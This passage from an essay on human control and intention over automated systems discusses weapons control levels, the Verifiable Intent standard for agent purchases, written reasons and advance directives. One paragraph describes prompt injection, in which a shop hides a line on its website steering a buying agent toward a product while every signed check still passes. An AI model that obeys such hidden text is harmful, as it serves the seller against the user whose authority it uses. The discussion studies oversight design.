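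*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later study in which Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They could locate particular failures, such as gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, but the method doesn't produce a score for which a regulator could set a minimum. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. The combination is sensible because people can feel in control when they are not, as the commander who thought the weapon could recognise ambulances presumably did.

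Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons often fail to single out one choice, a problem that better measurement would not solve. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, even though the two aren't exactly equal. An employer may also have good reasons to hire either of two applicants with different strengths. If software picks one, the choice fits the employer's reasons, but those reasons don't explain why it picked that applicant over the other. A manager could have settled it by deciding that the team needs experience more than new ideas, but when software picks, possibly nobody made that decision.

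Kozlovski also points out that "understand" is vague, since it could mean knowing how a system usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. In his example, a human resources executive named Herbert rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of an accredited system. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system made it, so in Kozlovski's view he is only a messenger. If tracing required only a general grasp of the system, Herbert might meet the condition and still be unable to tell April why he rejected her. If it required knowledge of the inner logic, hardly any system built on a large AI model would pass.

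### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that a single rule for all weapons would be either too strict for missile defence or too lax for everything else. But they say people must always be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

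How much control this requires depends on what the mission is, where the weapon operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini would write the answers as if-then rules. For example, *if* a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and *if* its surroundings are predictable enough, *then* a supervisor who can override it is sufficient. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms would generally need more control. The rules draw on five levels of control:

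| Level | Division of work | When it would be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | As an agreed exception, for example where planners have already chosen the target or no civilians are present |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | As an agreed exception, for defence against objects |
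| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the operator has in effect chosen the target |

States would have to agree on every exception, which makes the standard cautious but hard to adopt. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that major military powers have resisted a binding treaty.

A human in the loop, which organisations usually present as a safeguard, is at level 3. It would therefore be allowed only as an exception, because by default a person would have to choose the target rather than approve the machine's choice. This would make intention easier to establish, since a person who chose one target from several should be able to explain why.

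Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Brimstone, a British missile, to examine when a person, rather than the weapon, has chosen the target. In one mode, the missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks which to hit, so Amoroso and Tamburrini find that a link between the person and the target is missing. They contrast this with firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the operator has clearly chosen the targets. Before the Royal Air Force used the Brimstone in Afghanistan, it had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

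The levels specify who selects the target, but the problem in Maoz's example is how the plan works. At level 2, the reviewer could choose the munitions store from a list of five targets and still not know about the hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want weapons to explain their proposals, but this would help only if the explanations were accurate.

### Signing the shopping list

AI agents that buy things raise the same question about intention, usually with less at stake. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard for recording what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues for it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Clicking "buy" shows everyone involved what a customer has chosen, but a customer who delegates the purchase may be asleep when it happens.

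The standard relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if somebody has altered the signed text. A purchase goes through four steps:

1. The company that issued the customer's card signs a credential linking the customer to the card. Legal Context Protocol's summary of the standard says this lasts about a year.
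2. The customer confirms their identity with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, and their device signs the instructions.
3. The agent uses the signed instructions to make the purchase.
4. The resulting record joins the customer's identity, the instructions and the transaction. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, each party sees only the parts it needs.

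In the second step, the customer signs different things depending on the mode, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. In immediate mode, which has a human in the loop, the customer signs the final basket and price, and the authorisation lasts about 15 minutes. In autonomous mode, the customer signs a set of limits that also names the agent's key, and the authorisation lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes similar limits in Google's own payment protocol, including the permitted merchants and items.

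Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for less than $150 from a named shop within a week, and signs these limits. On the third day, the agent finds a non-returnable $149 pair with a separate pocket for each toe. The user thinks shoes like this look ridiculous and would have refused them at any price.

| Check | Signed limit | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Running shoes | Bought running shoes | Pass |
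| Price | Under $150 | Paid $149 | Pass |
| Shop | The named shop | Bought from that shop | Pass |
| Time | Within seven days | Bought on day three | Pass |
| Agent | The agent whose key the user named | Signed with that key | Pass |

The purchase passed every check, but the user didn't want it. The limits didn't mention the style, which the user cared about, or the right to return the shoes. Unlike Anscombe's shopper, who bought margarine instead of the butter on his list, the agent followed its list, but the list was incomplete.

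### What the signature proves

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, think the word "verifiable" confuses two questions. One is whether an action follows the rules, which a computer can check before the purchase and confirm afterwards. The other is whether the action does what the user wanted. Nobody can confirm this in the same way, they argue, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. They consider Verifiable Intent sound engineering and note that it doesn't claim to enforce the open-ended part of a user's instructions, but they object that its name could mislead auditors, regulators and customers. The signature proves that the agent had authority to act within certain limits, but not that the user meant to buy the particular item the agent bought.

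Under one proposal, a system would report whether an action passes or fails the rules and estimate how well it fits what the user wanted, stating how uncertain that estimate is. The harder an action is to reverse, the more confident the system would have to be before acting. An agent might buy returnable shoes without asking, but check with the user before buying a pair that can't be returned.

Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge two difficulties. Developers would have to tune the estimate using feedback, which reflects what users put up with rather than what they wanted. If the user dislikes the toe shoes but keeps them because returning them is impossible, the system may count the purchase as a success. And if the agent asks too often, people stop reading the questions and approve everything, which is the same problem the benefit official had.

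Their main example shows that stopping an agent can also go against what the user wanted. A user's agent has paid a deposit to reserve a flat when the letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. Security software correctly stops the transaction, and the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person dealing with the agency might have negotiated, or decided the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

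Bhatia and Neuman go too far in treating a person's intention as unknowable. Courts and employers routinely infer intentions from behaviour, and the user's previous five shoe purchases would be decent evidence of whether they intended this one. But such evidence still supports their practical conclusion, because it comes in degrees and shouldn't be recorded as a "pass".

Supporters can reply that the limits are what matter in a dispute. Fourez argues that a clear record lets everyone resolve problems quickly and fairly. If the agent had spent $190 or used another shop, the user could prove that it had exceeded its authority. If a user falsely denied authorising any purchase, the shop could prove otherwise. Neither dispute requires anyone to know what the user thinks of toe shoes, and shops would struggle to stay in business if customers could cancel final sales by saying they had pictured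 something else. Agency law also allows people to give authority in general terms.

This is a good defence of the record as proof of authority, and "Verifiable Authority" would have been an accurate name. It also suggests that the user has little reason to complain to the shop about the shoes, since the shop did nothing wrong, but can fairly ask the agent's developer why the agent chose something so unusual and irreversible without checking.

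Better limits would also help, although few people could list everything they would hate to own. A draft posted with the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, points out that the existing limits all concern the transaction itself, and proposes adding conditions about the surrounding circumstances.

A valid record can also hide someone else's intention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, gives an agent instructions that it follows with its user's authority. Suppose the shop had hidden a line on its website telling agents to prefer the toe shoes. Every check would still pass, but the person who intended this particular sale would be the seller, whom the record lists only as the merchant.

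### Reasons written before the click

A log could reveal more about a reviewer's intention if the reviewer had to write down what the action was for and which facts justified it before the "approve" button became active. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes something similar, based on tracing, for philosophers who write with AI. They would log their reasoning for individual decisions so that readers could inspect whether a person understood and endorsed what the AI produced.

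One way to tie an automated action to a person's intention is to have the reviewer write down a reason before the action is carried out. In a benefit office, an official who had read the file might write, "Started at the bakery on 3 March, and the payslip is above the limit." An official who was rushing and hadn't read it would have to invent a reason or admit to not having looked. British guidance already calls for a record of how the reviewer was involved, but not of what the reviewer was trying to achieve. A sincere written reason would also be good evidence that the official adopted the action, because it shows which description of the action the official had in mind. A reason written beforehand is also harder to tailor to a later complaint.

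If each reason takes two minutes to write, an official with 60 cases a day spends two hours of a seven-hour day writing reasons. An official with 300 cases would need ten hours. A department that really required reasons would have to hire more officials or stop fewer payments, and one that wanted to do neither would be tempted to offer a menu of ready-made reasons.

Officials could then choose "income above limit" three hundred times a day, and the log would look more thorough without containing more information. Software could also draft the reasons, as it drafted the report about the Chinese ship. To check whether the reasons are genuine, a department could slip in a few cases it knows to be wrong, such as a payslip with somebody else's name on it. If an official writes "income above limit" for that case, they haven't read the payslip.

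This is less certain to improve decisions, since committing to an answer first did not protect doctors from a failing AI in the heart sound experiment. But that experiment only tested early answers, and explaining a judgement might make people more willing to keep it.

A written reason is limited evidence of intention, even when it is recorded before the action. The employer who dismisses a pregnant worker can write "poor attendance" before the dismissal as easily as afterwards. Even an honest official can record only their own reasons, so the people who decided which claimants the software should look for would have to record theirs too.

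### Directives signed in advance

Nobody can write a reason for each action when a weapon acts in milliseconds or an underwater vehicle patrols for months with nothing to report. For these cases, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that a commander signs before the mission. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

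To prepare a directive, the commander would work through simulated situations with lawyers, technical experts and others. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The directive would cover nine areas, from the system's capabilities and the missions it may carry out to safety procedures and record-keeping. Two of these areas directly concern intention. One sets out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and the other divides responsibility between the manufacturer, for functions it designed, and the commander, for behaviour the commander authorised. Senior officers would have to understand a summary of the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

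Directives should also cover what a system will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel on a secret patrol should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. If the commander must answer this beforehand, investigators will know whether she meant the vessel to sail past.

Such a directive requires many hours of simulation and expert time, and patient commanders. Devitt also warns about decisions that become a formality. A patient's consent has little value if the doctors gave misleading information, and Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information can't take moral responsibility for what they sign. By that standard, a directive for Maoz's targeting system would be defective unless someone had discovered that the system might use hospitals.

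Advance care directives have shown some use, for example for people with dementia, but Devitt cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change its mind about the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because an enemy will adapt and look for situations that the directive didn't anticipate.

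In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a written "normative agenda" for AI agents, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must consult a person. They expect the first version to be incomplete, so the user inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary. After a week, most of the people it has declined are her students, who tend to ask at short notice, although she considers mentoring them one of her main duties. The agent has tracked her immediate reasons but missed her wider ones, and no one could have seen this from a single refusal. Baum and colleagues hold her answerable for the pattern whether or not she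 was at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

She didn't intend to neglect her students that week, and an agenda that mentioned mentoring would be evidence of that. If she reads the log, sees the pattern and leaves the agenda as it is, she can no longer call the next week's refusals an accident. How she responds to the log over repeated checks therefore provides evidence of her intention that no single set of instructions could.

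Devitt likewise expects commanders to learn from each operation and update the next directive. But while the head of the research group can apologise to her students and see them on Monday, a commander may be unable to make amends to the people an operation harmed. If the log shows that a drone waited until a truck was beside a clinic before striking, the commander can only add a rule to protect patients at the next clinic.
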